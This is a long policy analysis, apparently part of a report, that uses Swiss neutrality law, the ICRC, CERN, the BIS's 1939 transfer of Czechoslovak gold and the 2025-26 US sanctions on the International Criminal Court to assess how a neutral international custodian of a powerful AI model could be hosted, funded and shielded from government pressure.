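Critics on the Swiss left and in Moscow say Switzerland has given up its neutrality. Daniel Jositsch, a Social Democrat, told Parliament that the new export rules meant the country was no longer neutral, ThePrint reported. Russia's ambassador, Sergey Garmonin, said in December 2025 that Swiss neutrality no longer existed and cited steps towards NATO, according to Sputnik's *Supporters of Easing Swiss Arms Exports Rules Win at Referendum* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and Russia has an interest in discrediting a country that sanctions it.

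The Swiss government replies that neutrality has lasted because it can adapt. Foreign minister Ignazio Cassis made this argument in the Federal Council's *Neutrality initiative* (2026), when he opened the campaign against the stricter proposal. The September result gives him some support, although Swissinfo found that voters also doubted the motives of the initiative's backers.

The arms disputes offer evidence for both sides. Switzerland refused its largest neighbour and then the United States, at some cost to its industry, but it changed its law after customers began to go elsewhere. Swissinfo's *Swiss to vote on loosening arms-export restrictions* points out that the rules Switzerland relaxed had mostly been stricter than neutrality law required. The ban on arming one side in a war stayed in place. A custodian could therefore rely more on what neutrality law requires than on any extra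 protection Swiss law provided when the custodian arrived.

Foreign users will still judge Switzerland's neutrality for themselves. A Russian physicist whose government calls Switzerland hostile may not trust a Swiss custodian, even if Swiss lawyers are right about the law. Switzerland belongs to no military alliance, so Chinese, Indian and Brazilian scientists would probably see it as more neutral than Canada, but they would have noticed how quickly it adopted the EU's sanctions.

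### Whom the Host State Act can protect

Neutrality doesn't give an institution immunity from Swiss police and courts. The government can grant that under the Host State Act of 2007, usually in an agreement with the institution. The act covers several kinds of body:

- An intergovernmental organization is the clearest case.
- An international institution can qualify if it is organized like an intergovernmental body and does similar work.
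- A quasi-governmental organization can qualify if most of its members are states or public bodies.
- Some other international bodies can qualify in exceptional cases, for example if they play a key role in international relations.

An ordinary international charity does not qualify. It may get tax relief or help with work permits, but Swiss courts and police keep their usual powers over it. LawZero would probably be in this position if it moved to Geneva in its present form.

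Even so, the Swiss law is more flexible than the Canadian one, which requires an organization to have at least two member states. Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poorer countries, is a foundation under Swiss law whose board includes governments, UN agencies and the Gates Foundation. Switzerland recognized it as an international institution in 2009 and gave it immunities. The International Committee of the Red Cross, a private association, has its own agreement with Switzerland. A custodian could copy Gavi by starting as a Swiss foundation, giving governments seats on its board and then applying for immunity. This would be much faster than negotiating a treaty among many countries.

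The drawback is that the Federal Council decides how much protection each body gets, which can range from little more than tax relief to inviolable premises and full immunity from suit.

### What Bern can order without immunity

A custodian without immunity would face powers much like those in Canada. Swiss prosecutors can order it to hand over documents and data, and can search its premises if it refuses. The Intelligence Service Act lets the Federal Intelligence Service hack into computers and intercept communications, but only with approval from a court and the defence minister.

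A separate law governs the surveillance of post and telecommunications. In January 2025 the government proposed to extend the duties in its implementing ordinance. The proposal would have required many online services with 5,000 or more users to be able to identify them, and large services to keep data about their users' communications. Proton, a Geneva company that sells encrypted email, threatened to leave the country. It put the servers for its new AI assistant outside Switzerland, citing the legal uncertainty.

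A custodian that only answered questions might not count as a communication service, though one that let scientists exchange messages about their results probably would. The episode matters mainly because it shows that the Federal Council can change an ordinance by itself. Voters can force a referendum on a new act of Parliament but not on an ordinance, so the rules on query records could tighten without the public vote that people often count among Switzerland's safeguards.

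The government has broader powers in a crisis. Under the National Economic Supply Act, it can temporarily regulate vital goods and services during a severe shortage. In 2022, fearing a winter electricity shortage, it drafted rules to ration power for large users. A data centre would be an obvious target for such rules. During active service, the army can also requisition property, which could include computers.

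The constitution lets the Federal Council issue emergency ordinances to protect the country's security or its interests abroad. It used these powers in March 2023, when Credit Suisse was close to collapse. Over one weekend it arranged for a rival, UBS, to buy Credit Suisse without a vote by either bank's shareholders, while the financial regulator wiped out about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's bonds. A Swiss court ruled the write-off unlawful in October 2025 but, like the Canadian ruling on the Emergencies Act, this came long after the event. Switzerland had strong reasons to act over Credit Suisse, and might think its reasons were equally strong if a custodian seemed about to lose control of a dangerous system.

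Swiss law also gives a private custodian some protection from foreign governments. Article 271 of the criminal code forbids carrying out official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission. American investigators who wanted the custodian's records would normally have to ask the Swiss authorities for help, and the custodian could challenge the request in a Swiss court. The investigators might not need Swiss help if an American cloud company stored the records.

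### Pressure from Washington and Brussels

Switzerland belongs to neither the EU nor NATO, so it often has to negotiate with larger powers alone. In August 2025 the United States put a tariff of 39 per cent on most Swiss goods, compared with 15 per cent for the EU. In November the two governments announced a deal to cut it to 15 per cent, and Swiss companies promised to invest US$200 billion in the United States. There is no public evidence that Washington asked for any change in Swiss neutrality. A few months later Switzerland stopped licensing new arms exports to the United States. Its willingness to do this even after the tariff dispute is a point in its favour as a host, but the arms trade with the United States was worth far less to Switzerland than the trade the tariffs had threatened.

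The EU has used access to research in a similar way. After Switzerland broke off talks on a broad treaty with the EU in 2021, the EU shut it out of full membership in Horizon Europe, its main research programme. Swiss scientists could still join many projects, usually with Swiss money, but could no longer lead them. Switzerland regained full membership from 2025, but the programme ends in 2027, and the EU can reserve research on sensitive technologies for its own members. A large European AI project could therefore exclude Swiss institutions, even if a custodian in Geneva depended on the same researchers and suppliers.

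Switzerland nevertheless wants to become a centre for AI institutions. In January 2024 its foreign ministry and its two federal universities helped launch the International Computation and AI Network, which aims to give researchers in poorer countries access to computing power. Geneva is due to host the next global AI summit in 2027. Switzerland also has a powerful public supercomputer, Alps, in Lugano. The federal universities and the national supercomputing centre used it to train Apertus, a language model that they released in September 2025. Anyone can download Apertus's weights, so the project gave Switzerland no experience of keeping a model secure.

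## How an institution keeps or loses its own neutrality: the ICRC and CERN

Neutrality law restricts the Swiss government but does not make an institution in Geneva neutral. To be neutral, the institution needs its own practice of not taking sides, known as institutional neutrality, which it can keep or abandon whatever its host does. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has not taken sides for most of its history, which has harmed its reputation somewhat. CERN, a few kilometres away, cut its ties with Russian institutes after the invasion of Ukraine, though the Swiss government did not make it do so.

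### A private association with a treaty body's protection

Five citizens of Geneva founded the ICRC in 1863. It is still a private association under Swiss law, and its governing assembly consists of Swiss citizens who choose new members themselves. But governments have also given it a role in the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which nearly every country has ratified. The conventions let its delegates visit prisoners of war and talk to them in private.

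Switzerland protects the ICRC much as it protects CERN. The 1993 *Agreement between the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Swiss Federal Council* recognizes the ICRC's international legal personality and guarantees its "independence and freedom of action". It also makes the ICRC's premises, archives and data media inviolable.

The ICRC's 1993 agreement with Switzerland differs from CERN's in ways that matter to a custodian. It has no equivalent of Article 26, CERN's security clause. A custodian could cite this as evidence that Switzerland can do without such a clause, although a government has less to fear from an aid organization than from a powerful AI. ICRC employees can also take employment disputes to court, so an institution can have immunity without denying its staff access to a court. But either side can end the agreement with two years' notice, without first trying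 to revise it.

Switzerland and the ICRC first amended the agreement in November 2020, mainly its provisions on data protection and staff social security, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland and ICRC update HQ accord to boost ‘capacity for action’*. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Switzerland and ICRC adapt to the challenges of digitalisation* (2020) explains the need for better data protection with an example from Rwanda. In 1994 a radio station in Kigali broadcast the names and addresses of Tutsis in hiding, and the ICRC now holds equally dangerous information about people in many conflicts. A custodian could ask for the same protection for its query records, though a treaty does not stop hackers, who stole ICRC data in 2022.

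### Silence in exchange for access

ICRC delegates who find that guards are beating prisoners normally complain in private to the authorities responsible. Governments and rebel groups let the delegates in largely because they expect them to tell nobody else. Every employee signs a pledge of discretion, and the ICRC does not let its staff testify in court about what they learn at work.

In 1999, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) had to decide whether to respect this practice. It was preparing to try several Bosnian Serbs for crimes in the town of Bosanski Šamac. IWPR's *Red Cross* (1999) reports that a former ICRC translator, who had gone with ICRC staff to detention centres, contacted the prosecutor and offered to give evidence.

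The decision, the ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Simic et al* (1999), sets out the arguments. The prosecution said that the ICRC had no right to silence a willing witness and that the court could protect the ICRC's interests by other means. It added that the ICRC sometimes issued public statements about violations, so it was not consistently confidential. The ICRC replied that these statements never named individuals, and that warring parties would close their prisons to it if its staff might later testify. It argued that the tribunal should admit such evidence only if the crimes were extremely grave, the case could not go ahead without it, and the ICRC's work would not suffer.

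Two of the three judges gave the ICRC even more than this, holding that it had a right to keep the translator's evidence out of court and that the tribunal could not weigh this right against the needs of the trial. They reasoned that the 188 states that had ratified the Geneva Conventions had accepted confidentiality as necessary to the ICRC's work. The third judge, David Hunt, agreed that the translator should not testify but doubted that the right was absolute. He asked whether a court should convict an innocent person because the vital evidence of innocence came from an ICRC employee. The International Criminal Court later wrote a privilege for the ICRC into its own rules.

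A custodian could not rely on the 1999 ruling, which rests on the ICRC's special tasks under the Geneva Conventions. The custodian's member states would have to promise by treaty that their courts would not demand its query records or its staff's testimony. Hunt's objection would be harder to dismiss, since the records might identify someone who had used the AI to design a pathogen. The treaty should therefore specify which crimes justify disclosure and who decides.

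The ICRC has drawn public criticism for its silence. In October 1942, when its members already had reports that Germany was murdering Jews, they considered a public appeal about the treatment of civilians and decided against it. The ICRC has since acknowledged that its response to the Holocaust was a failure. Philipp Etter, an ICRC member who was also president of Switzerland that year, was one of those who argued against the appeal. A host government can influence an institution's neutrality through a single member of its governing body, without giving the institution an order.

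More recently, Ukrainian officials have accused the ICRC of doing too little for prisoners of war in Russia, and Israelis have criticized it for failing to visit hostages in Gaza. In both cases it needed the captors' permission, which it mostly did not get. Its discretion is meant to secure such access, but here it exposed the ICRC to criticism without doing so.

### How CERN broke with Russia

CERN worked with Soviet physicists through much of the Cold War. Before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia took part in its work, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Russia was an observer at CERN, not a member, so it had no vote in the council that decided what to do about these scientists.

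On 8 March 2022 the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status and stopped new projects with Russian institutions. It also promised to observe international sanctions, although CERN's immunities would have made it hard for anyone to force it to. In June 2022 the council announced that it intended to end CERN's cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus, and it confirmed the decision in December 2023. These agreements normally run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' notice (CERN 2023). The council let the agreement with Belarus expire on 27 June 2024 and the one with Russia on 30 November 2024.

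CERN does not publish how its members vote. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), which republishes an investigation by the Russian science outlet T-invariant, cites a report that Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained in December 2023. If this is right, Switzerland, as host, did not vote for CERN's break with Russia even though it had adopted the EU's sanctions. The other member states chose the break, and no host-state agreement could have prevented it.

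The ban applied to institutes, not nationalities. The Moscow Times' *Some 500 Scientists to Be Impacted* (2024) notes that Russians who worked for institutes elsewhere could continue, and about 90 scientists found new employers in time to stay. Around 100 doctoral students who had to leave kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses. CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in funding for running costs and 50 million francs' worth of promised equipment and other contributions.

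The council treated the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) differently. JINR is an international organization with 16 member countries, but its laboratories are in Dubna, outside Moscow. Ending CERN's agreement with it required a two-thirds majority. According to T-invariant, a vote in March 2024 fell short because Germany abstained. In June, only 13 of the 23 member states voted to end the agreement. It stayed in place, as did the restrictions of March 2022, and only JINR scientists who already worked with CERN may take part.

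Opponents of JINR dispute that it is really international. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on one of CERN's experiments, told Physics Today that JINR collaborates with at least 78 Russian institutes under foreign sanctions. Public records show that Russia provides nearly 80 per cent of JINR's budget and 93 per cent of its employees. President Putin's visit a week before the June vote hurt its case. Others, such as the German physicist Hannes Jung, want to keep JINR as a channel to Russian science until the war ends.

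This channel also depended on the Russian government's cooperation, and Russia helped close it. Mikhail Kovalchuk, who heads the Kurchatov Institute and is close to Putin, forbade scientists under his control to join JINR as a way back into CERN. Meduza reports that he called the return of Russian specialists from Geneva a "gift" to Russia.

Supporters of CERN's break with Russia point out that Russian scientific institutes had publicly backed the war in Ukraine. That is a serious reason, and continuing as before would also have been a political choice. But CERN took no comparable step when the United States, an observer, and Britain, a member, invaded Iraq in 2003. A Chinese government deciding whether to trust a custodian with a mostly Western council would notice the difference.

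### The Czechoslovak gold

An institution can also help an aggressor by following its rules exactly. Governments and central banks set up the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel in 1930 to handle German reparations, and it soon became a bank for central banks. Its founding treaty gave it special immunities. In March 1939 Czechoslovakia's central bank had gold in London, in a Bank of England account in the BIS's name.

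German troops occupied Prague on 15 March. Three days later, two Czechoslovak officials signed an order to transfer the gold to the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank. One of them, Josef Malík, later escaped to Paris and confirmed in a letter that both had acted under pressure (Michálek, 2017, *The Tripartite Commission and the Czechoslovak Monetary Gold*).

The BIS carried out the order. An internal history by the Bank of England records that on 21 March the BIS asked the Bank to move about £5.6 million in gold, some 23 tonnes, from one numbered account to another. The Bank's officials were fairly sure that the first account was Czechoslovak and believed that the second was German. They moved the gold the same day. By the end of the month, about £4 million of it had gone to the Belgian and Dutch central banks, and London buyers had taken the rest.

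Nearly everyone involved could cite a rule. In a newspaper interview archived in Papers Past's *Czech Gold*, Johan Beyen, the BIS's president, called the transfer "purely a technical matter". He said Swiss law did not require the BIS to examine whether the Czechoslovak bank's orders were legitimate. According to Hansard (1939), the record of Parliament, the British government had asked the Bank of England on 16 March to consult it before making any exceptional transfers of Czechoslovak gold. But in June the chancellor told Parliament that treaties prevented the government from stopping the Bank from obeying the BIS. Montagu Norman, governor of the Bank of England and a director of the BIS, refused to join a French protest because he thought it dangerous for directors to put political pressure on the BIS's president.

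The BIS's immunity therefore protected the transfer from the governments that might have stopped it. When war broke out in September 1939, Britain changed its position and ordered the Bank of England not to carry out any BIS instruction that might benefit the enemy. Norman objected that neutral countries would think Britain ignored its agreements whenever that suited it.

In December 1939 the BIS wrote down a code of neutral conduct, reprinted in its *Introductory note on the Bank for International Settlements, 1930-1945* (1997). Under the code, the BIS would not, for example, carry out a transaction for one warring country's central bank in an enemy's currency. This rule would not have saved the Czechoslovak gold, because Britain and Germany were still at peace in March 1939 and the order came from the gold's owner. The code also didn't stop the BIS from accepting gold as interest from the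 Reichsbank during the war. Germany had looted 3.7 tonnes of that gold from the Belgian and Dutch central banks, and the BIS returned that amount in 1948. Czechoslovakia had to wait until 1982 to recover its share of the gold that the Allies had found.

A custodian could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose one member state occupies another, and the occupied country's science ministry asks the custodian to send its query records to an institute in the occupier's capital. The request has the right signature and password. A custodian that checks only the signature and password will comply, and can truthfully say that it treated every member alike.

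### Rules, money and governors

A custodian should write its access rules before any crisis, and the rules should cover coercion as well as war. If armed force changes who controls a member's government, the custodian could freeze that member's account until an independent panel decides who may represent it. Rules are also fairer if members accept them before knowing whom they will hurt. CERN's notice periods gave its Russian colleagues more than two years to find other jobs, but the council didn't decide what consequences Russia should face until after it invaded Ukraine.

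Members may find it hard to agree on what triggers a suspension, since no government that invades another calls it aggression. The custodian could rely on a vote of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In March 2022, 141 states voted there to deplore Russia's aggression. Such votes are also political, but the custodian's own members would not have to judge one another.

Funding affects an institution's neutrality because donors can leave, or threaten to. CERN could afford to lose Russia's contributions, which were tiny compared with its yearly budget of more than a billion francs. Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth of what the member states provide. JINR has a treaty and 16 members, but many outsiders treat it as a Russian laboratory because Russia pays for most of it. The ICRC depends mainly on voluntary contributions from governments, with the United States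 as its largest donor for many years. When donations fell short in 2023, it had to cut jobs and close offices.

Private money could make a custodian less dependent on governments. In 2024 CERN received US$48 million from a fund set up by Eric Schmidt, Google's former head, and his wife Wendy, to develop AI for analysing data from the Large Hadron Collider. Charlotte Warakaulle, CERN's director of international relations, called it CERN's first private gift for pure research, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Google CEO Funds AI Research at Europe’s Top Physics Hub CERN*. In December 2025 CERN announced that Schmidt's fund and other private donors had pledged about €860 million towards its planned next collider.

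The 2024 gift is too small to give Schmidt much control over CERN, but it was larger than all the funding LawZero had at its launch, and a gift of that size could let its donor dominate a young custodian. Private donors also have a nationality and often strong views about geopolitics. Warakaulle herself called CERN a traditional "bridge builder" while warning that Europe and the United States could lose their lead in physics if China built its collider first. A custodian could cap each donor's share of its budget, counting a government and donors from the same country as one, and keep enough in reserve to survive for two years without its largest donor.

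The third safeguard, having governors and staff from rival states, has a mixed record. British and German central bankers sat together on the BIS's board in 1939, but this did not protect Czechoslovakia. The ICRC instead takes all its governors from one neutral country. This has helped it earn wide trust, but it also left the ICRC vulnerable to that country's fears in 1942. CERN's council had no Russian member to argue against the break with Russia, although the two-thirds rule did protect JINR.

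Voting rules probably matter more than the number of nationalities represented. In a custodian with twenty members, a simple majority of eleven could expel a rival. A two-thirds rule would require fourteen votes, so seven members could block an expulsion by voting against it or abstaining. But those seven could also protect a member that was plainly abusing the system. It may be better to let a simple majority suspend a member for a few months and require two-thirds to make the suspension permanent.

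Staff from rival countries would also help, because they could see whether the custodian was secretly favouring someone. But they would be the obvious people for their governments to recruit as spies, so a custodian might let them inspect its logs and decisions while keeping them, like most other staff, away from the weights.

### When the service is an advantage

These arrangements assume that a custodian can be neutral at all. The ICRC's visits help prisoners on both sides without strengthening either army. CERN published its results, so excluding Russia denied the country experience and prestige more than secrets. But a powerful AI might improve a country's weapons, industry and medicine at the same time. Giving two enemies equal access would favor the one with more factories and engineers to use the answers, and refusing both would also affect them unequally.

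A defender of neutrality can reply that the law requires only equal treatment from a neutral state, not equal effects. The custodian could promise the same and let each government judge whether membership is still worthwhile. This standard is coherent, but the BIS met it in March 1939, and few people outside the bank were satisfied with it.

The BIS's later conduct suggests that a custodian could instead do much less in wartime. The BIS mostly wound down its business during the war, and its foreign exchange turnover fell from 348 million Swiss gold francs in 1939–40 to 4 million in 1943–44. A custodian could restrict itself to questions whose answers both sides would want the other to have, such as how to contain an epidemic or prevent a reactor accident. Few questions would qualify, and even those answers could help a war effort, since a vaccine also keeps soldiers healthy.

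The BIS also survived because officials on both sides of the war expected to need it later. British and German officials valued it as a postwar meeting place, and European central bankers saved it after an international conference called for its abolition in 1944. A custodian would have the same protection only while governments could not get what it offers elsewhere. A government that had copied the weights and could run them at home would lose little by breaking with the custodian.

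## Sanctions by a state that is not the host: the International Criminal Court

Unlike the BIS in wartime, the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague cannot rely on its usefulness to protect it from the United States. The court tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, and has 125 member countries, not including the United States. In July 2026 Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, promised to take the court apart "brick by brick, if necessary", according to JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces* (2026). The US government has no authority over the court's building in the Netherlands, so it has put pressure on the banks, companies and people the court depends on.

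### How a listing works

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the American President can impose blocking sanctions, which freeze foreigners' property, after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. In *Imposing Sanctions on the International Criminal Court*, Trump (2025) found that any effort by the court to investigate, arrest or prosecute Americans without their government's consent was such a threat. He applied the same finding to citizens of Israel and other allies that have not accepted the court's jurisdiction.

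The Secretary of State then chooses the targets. The order allows three grounds for choosing a foreign person or body:

- taking a direct part in such an investigation or prosecution;
- giving money, goods, services or technology to support it, or to support anyone already sanctioned;
- belonging to, or acting for, someone already sanctioned.

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) adds targets' names to its list of Specially Designated Nationals (the SDN list). It gives them no warning, since they might move their money.

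Under OFAC's *International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2025), an American bank that holds a deposit for a newly listed body must freeze the money, keep it in an interest-bearing account and report it. The bank may not use the deposit to settle a debt the body owes it, and nobody can enforce a court judgment against the deposit without a licence. An American software company must also stop serving the body, because the rules treat services and contracts as property, and anyone who wilfully violates the rules commits a crime.

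These duties apply to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, to companies formed under American law, and to anyone lawfully in the United States. They cover an American company's foreign branches but not its subsidiaries incorporated abroad, as Steptoe's *Understanding U.S. Sanctions Against The International Criminal Court* (2026) explains.

Foreign companies still have good reason to be careful. A dollar payment usually passes through an American bank, and a foreign company can be liable if it causes that bank to break the rules. A company that supplies a listed body can also be listed. Many firms outside the United States therefore refuse to deal with a target even though no law requires them to, a practice known as over-compliance.

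OFAC can make exceptions by issuing licences. A general licence covers anyone whose business fits its terms, while a specific licence covers a single applicant. OFAC reserves the right to exclude any person or transaction from either kind.

### Why the host's promise does not help

Under a host-state agreement signed in 2007, the Netherlands gives the court much the same protection as Switzerland gives CERN. But the United States is not a party to this agreement or to the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, so neither binds it.

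The United States can also sanction the court without making the Dutch government break its promise. It gives orders to American companies and citizens, who must obey American law, and takes no action against the court's building in The Hague. A supplier cannot use its contract with the court as grounds to refuse, because Trump's order applies regardless of earlier contracts.

A custodian would be in the same position as the Court, whichever country hosted it. Immunities in the United States like those ITER has would add little protection, since the President decides on sanctions and could also withdraw the immunities.

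### From one prosecutor to the whole court

Trump had already sanctioned court officials in 2020, and President Biden lifted those sanctions in April 2021. The order of 6 February 2025 named only Karim Khan, then the court's chief prosecutor. The State Department added four judges in June. In August it added two more judges and two deputy prosecutors, including Kimberly Prost of Canada and Nicolas Guillou of France, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio announces sanctions against four more International Criminal Court officials*. Three Palestinian human rights groups and a UN expert are also on the list. OFAC added the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, on 18 August 2026, according to its *International Criminal Court-related Designations* (2026). By then the list included 13 current and former court officials.

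The sanctions did much more to individuals than freeze savings in New York. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider, and that his British bank accounts had been blocked. Microsoft disputes part of this report and has said that it never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Both could be true if only Khan's account was cut off, but it would still be unclear whether Microsoft or the court disconnected it.

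Prost lost the use of her bank cards. Payments on a card issued by a Canadian or Dutch bank usually run over the network of an American company, Visa or Mastercard. She and her colleagues also found it very hard to exchange currencies or send money to their families. According to the encyclopedia entry *Executive Order 14203*, she described these as "small annoyances" that become "paralysing" when they all come at once.

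On 9 October 2026 the United States listed the court itself. Steptoe reports that Rubio said he had held back, hoping the court or its members would change course. OFAC issued four general licences the same day, which the National Law Review describes in detail.

| Licence | What it allows | End date |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Member states' contributions, salaries, health insurance, rent, utilities and routine services | 7 April 2027 |
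| 14 | Telephone and internet services, office software, cybersecurity, data storage and backup | None stated |
| 15 | Pension payments | None stated |
| 16 | Detention and care of nine named detainees | None stated |

None of the licences covers people who are on the list in their own right. An American company may therefore supply the court with software, but it may not serve Akane or Prost. Licence 14 also leaves export controls in force. It has no end date, but OFAC could withdraw it.

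According to the State Department's fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026), licence 13 gives member states time to show "meaningful progress" on American concerns and can change depending on that progress. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls this an ultimatum that would let the Trump administration decide whom the court can prosecute.

Specialists describe the banks' duties during these six months differently. According to the National Law Review, American banks should block the court's accounts now and check each payment against the licences. The duty to block starts when the six months end, according to Steptoe. A cautious bank will probably follow the stricter reading or close the account.

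### How the court defended itself

Court officials spent months preparing for a listing. They moved office computers from Microsoft software to open-source equivalents, which anyone may run and modify without the supplier's permission. This defence is still largely untested, because licence 14 lets American companies keep serving the court. It would matter much more if OFAC withdrew the licence, but it should already help the sanctioned judges, who can use an email system that the court runs without an American supplier.

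The court also paid part of its staff's 2026 salaries in advance, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions*. A freeze on the court's accounts wouldn't affect money already in employees' own accounts, so this protects families from a missed payday. But the protection is temporary, since the court needs new money for the following months. Japan, the largest contributor, agreed to pay its 2027 share in 2026, which Akane said would cover nearly two months of the court's spending, according to UA.News' *ICC president to seek support after US sanctions*.

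The sanctions have made it harder for the court to use the money it has. They cut it off from American banks and from dollars, and have left few other banks willing to serve it. The court can pay its Dutch rent in euros, but it is harder to fund an investigation in a country where people prefer dollars. The court also ended a contract with a French insurer and had to make new arrangements for health insurance.

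Moving the court's annual meeting worked better. Its members had planned to meet in New York, but American sanctions and visa restrictions might have kept out judges and some delegates. Libnanews' *CPI* reports that on 28 September they moved the meeting to The Hague, much as the UN General Assembly had moved to Geneva to hear Yasser Arafat.

The court has been least able to protect itself against the loss of partners, whom neither open-source software nor early payment can bring back. A project to provide medical care for victims fell more than a year behind after a partner organization pulled out because of the sanctions, according to the head of the court's Trust Fund for Victims. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) says that fear of American retaliation could also stop groups from giving evidence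 or representing victims.

The court has kept working despite the sanctions. The trial of Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, began on 30 November. But licence 13 still covered most of the court's routine payments that day, so the trial's opening is weak evidence of how the court will manage after 7 April.

### ABN Amro and the European blocking statute

The Dutch bank ABN Amro handles the court's finances. It also has a clearing division, which settles share trades and does a lot of business in the United States (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ABN Amro caught in crossfire amid ICC sanctions*). The US government could fine the bank, prosecute it or, in the worst case, put it on the sanctions list. The clearing division made a net profit of €298 million in 2025, when the court's entire budget was about €195 million, so the bank has far more to lose than it could earn from the court.

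Cedric Ryngaert, a law professor at Utrecht University, told the Dutch broadcaster RTL that the American rules are "not at all clearly worded", so companies can't tell whether they are covered. A European Parliament report found over-compliance among banks, insurers and digital service providers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urged to shield global justice system from rising foreign pressure*.

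The EU has a law against this kind of pressure. The blocking statute, a regulation of 1996, forbids European companies to comply with the foreign sanctions listed in its annex. Al-Haq's *Defending Justice* (2025), a brief by a Palestinian human rights group that the United States later sanctioned, explains how the EU could add Trump's order to the annex. The statute would then work in several ways:

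1. European companies could not obey the order, directly or indirectly.
2. A company that would suffer serious damage by ignoring the order could ask the European Commission for permission to obey it.
3. European courts would not enforce American judgments based on the order.
4. A company that lost money because of the order could sue to recover it.

National governments set and enforce the penalties, and Al-Haq found that they had used the statute little and in different ways.

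The Coalition argues that the EU should not use the six months as an excuse for delay, and Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urges the Commission to act before the licence expires. Belgium's foreign minister has also called for activating the statute, and the European Parliament backed activation by 438 votes to 168. The Dutch cabinet had earlier told members of parliament that it would push for activation if it expected new sanctions to seriously hamper the court.

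Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, calls the statute a last resort, and the Commission has given no date for using it, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026). EU officials want to use the six months for diplomacy. Another reason to hesitate is that the statute could force ABN Amro to break either European or American law.

The EU's blocking statute has a weak record. The EU extended it in 2018 to protect trade with Iran from renewed American sanctions, but large European companies left Iran anyway. A payment channel that European governments set up for trade with Iran completed only one transaction before they closed it. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company may end a contract with a sanctioned customer without giving reasons. The company must justify itself if there is evidence that it was obeying American sanctions, but a careful bank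 will leave little evidence of this.

The court's case is easier in some respects. It wants to hold euros and pay its bills, whereas the companies in Iran were weighing large investments against access to the American market. All EU countries belong to the court, and the Dutch state is ABN Amro's largest shareholder. American officials might hesitate to punish an ally's bank for obeying European law. The bank's directors could at least cite the statute to them, though relying on it would be a considerable risk.

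### An account at a central bank

Infokava reports that diplomats are also discussing whether the European Central Bank could handle the court's money, and want a solution by mid-February. Pieter Omtzigt, a former Dutch member of parliament, has called for both the blocking statute and accounts at European central banks. A central bank has no American shareholders or retail customers. The United States could still threaten it, but sanctioning the bank that issues the euro would be far more drastic than fining ABN Amro.

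This would keep the court's reserves safe, but when the court paid a translator in Kampala or an insurer in Paris, the recipient's bank would still have to be willing to take the money. Tom Berendsen, the Dutch foreign minister, called finding a way to keep international payments flowing "challenging", according to The Hague Insider's *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* (2026). A custodian that needed parts from Taiwan and engineers from Bangalore would face the same difficulty.

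### What the members might concede

The court's members met in The Hague on 30 November for a session due to end on 7 December. They expected to agree on who might lead talks with Washington but not on what to offer, according to the Reuters report *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026).

The court can try a non-member's citizens for crimes committed in a member country. The United States wants to limit it to trying citizens of member states. According to Yeni Safak's *EU's Kallas backs ICC amid US tensions, says court targets war crimes*, Rubio has also asked for written guarantees that the court will leave Americans alone. Diplomats have discussed exempting soldiers on international missions and clarifying whether the court can prosecute sitting leaders of non-member countries. Human rights groups oppose any such deal. An exemption for sitting leaders would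 also protect Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, whom the court wants to try over the deportation of Ukrainian children.

Two-thirds of the members must approve an amendment to the Rome Statute before it goes to ratification. Infokava cites an estimate that a vote could come in December 2027 at the earliest, eight months after the main licence expires. The members would therefore have to offer something quicker and less formal, such as an agreed interpretation of the existing rules. Seven countries have announced their withdrawal over the past year, and diplomats say the United States and Russia are pressing others to follow.

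The court's earlier restraint did not protect it. Its prosecutor had already given low priority to allegations against American forces and the CIA in the Afghanistan investigation. Trump's order still cited investigations of American personnel, along with the arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. A custodian that gave in to one demand could not assume it would face no more.

### The same six months for a custodian

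Suppose twenty countries, without the United States, set up a custodian near Geneva, and the custodian refuses an American demand to cut off Chinese scientists. On 9 October the United States puts the custodian on its sanctions list and issues the same licences that it gave the court.

**Banks.** The custodian's deposits in New York freeze at once, but each of the court's licences allows payments from frozen accounts for licensed purposes. The custodian should pay its bills from those dollars first, because it will be unable to use whatever remains there on 7 April. Its Swiss bank may well have as much business in the United States as ABN Amro. The EU's blocking statute would not oblige that bank to keep the account, since Switzerland is not in the EU. A custodian in Montréal might be worse off, because Canada's largest banks have big American operations. Either custodian could ask its host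 in advance to promise it an account at the national central bank.

The custodian has a more urgent problem if it rents machines from an American cloud company. Licence 14 covers data storage, backup and what the National Law Review calls "related cloud services", but it is unclear whether this includes the computing needed to run a powerful AI. Licence 13 might cover the computing as an existing contract, but only until April. The company would then have to stop providing it, and without a licence it could not return the custodian's files, because it may not transfer a blocked body's property.

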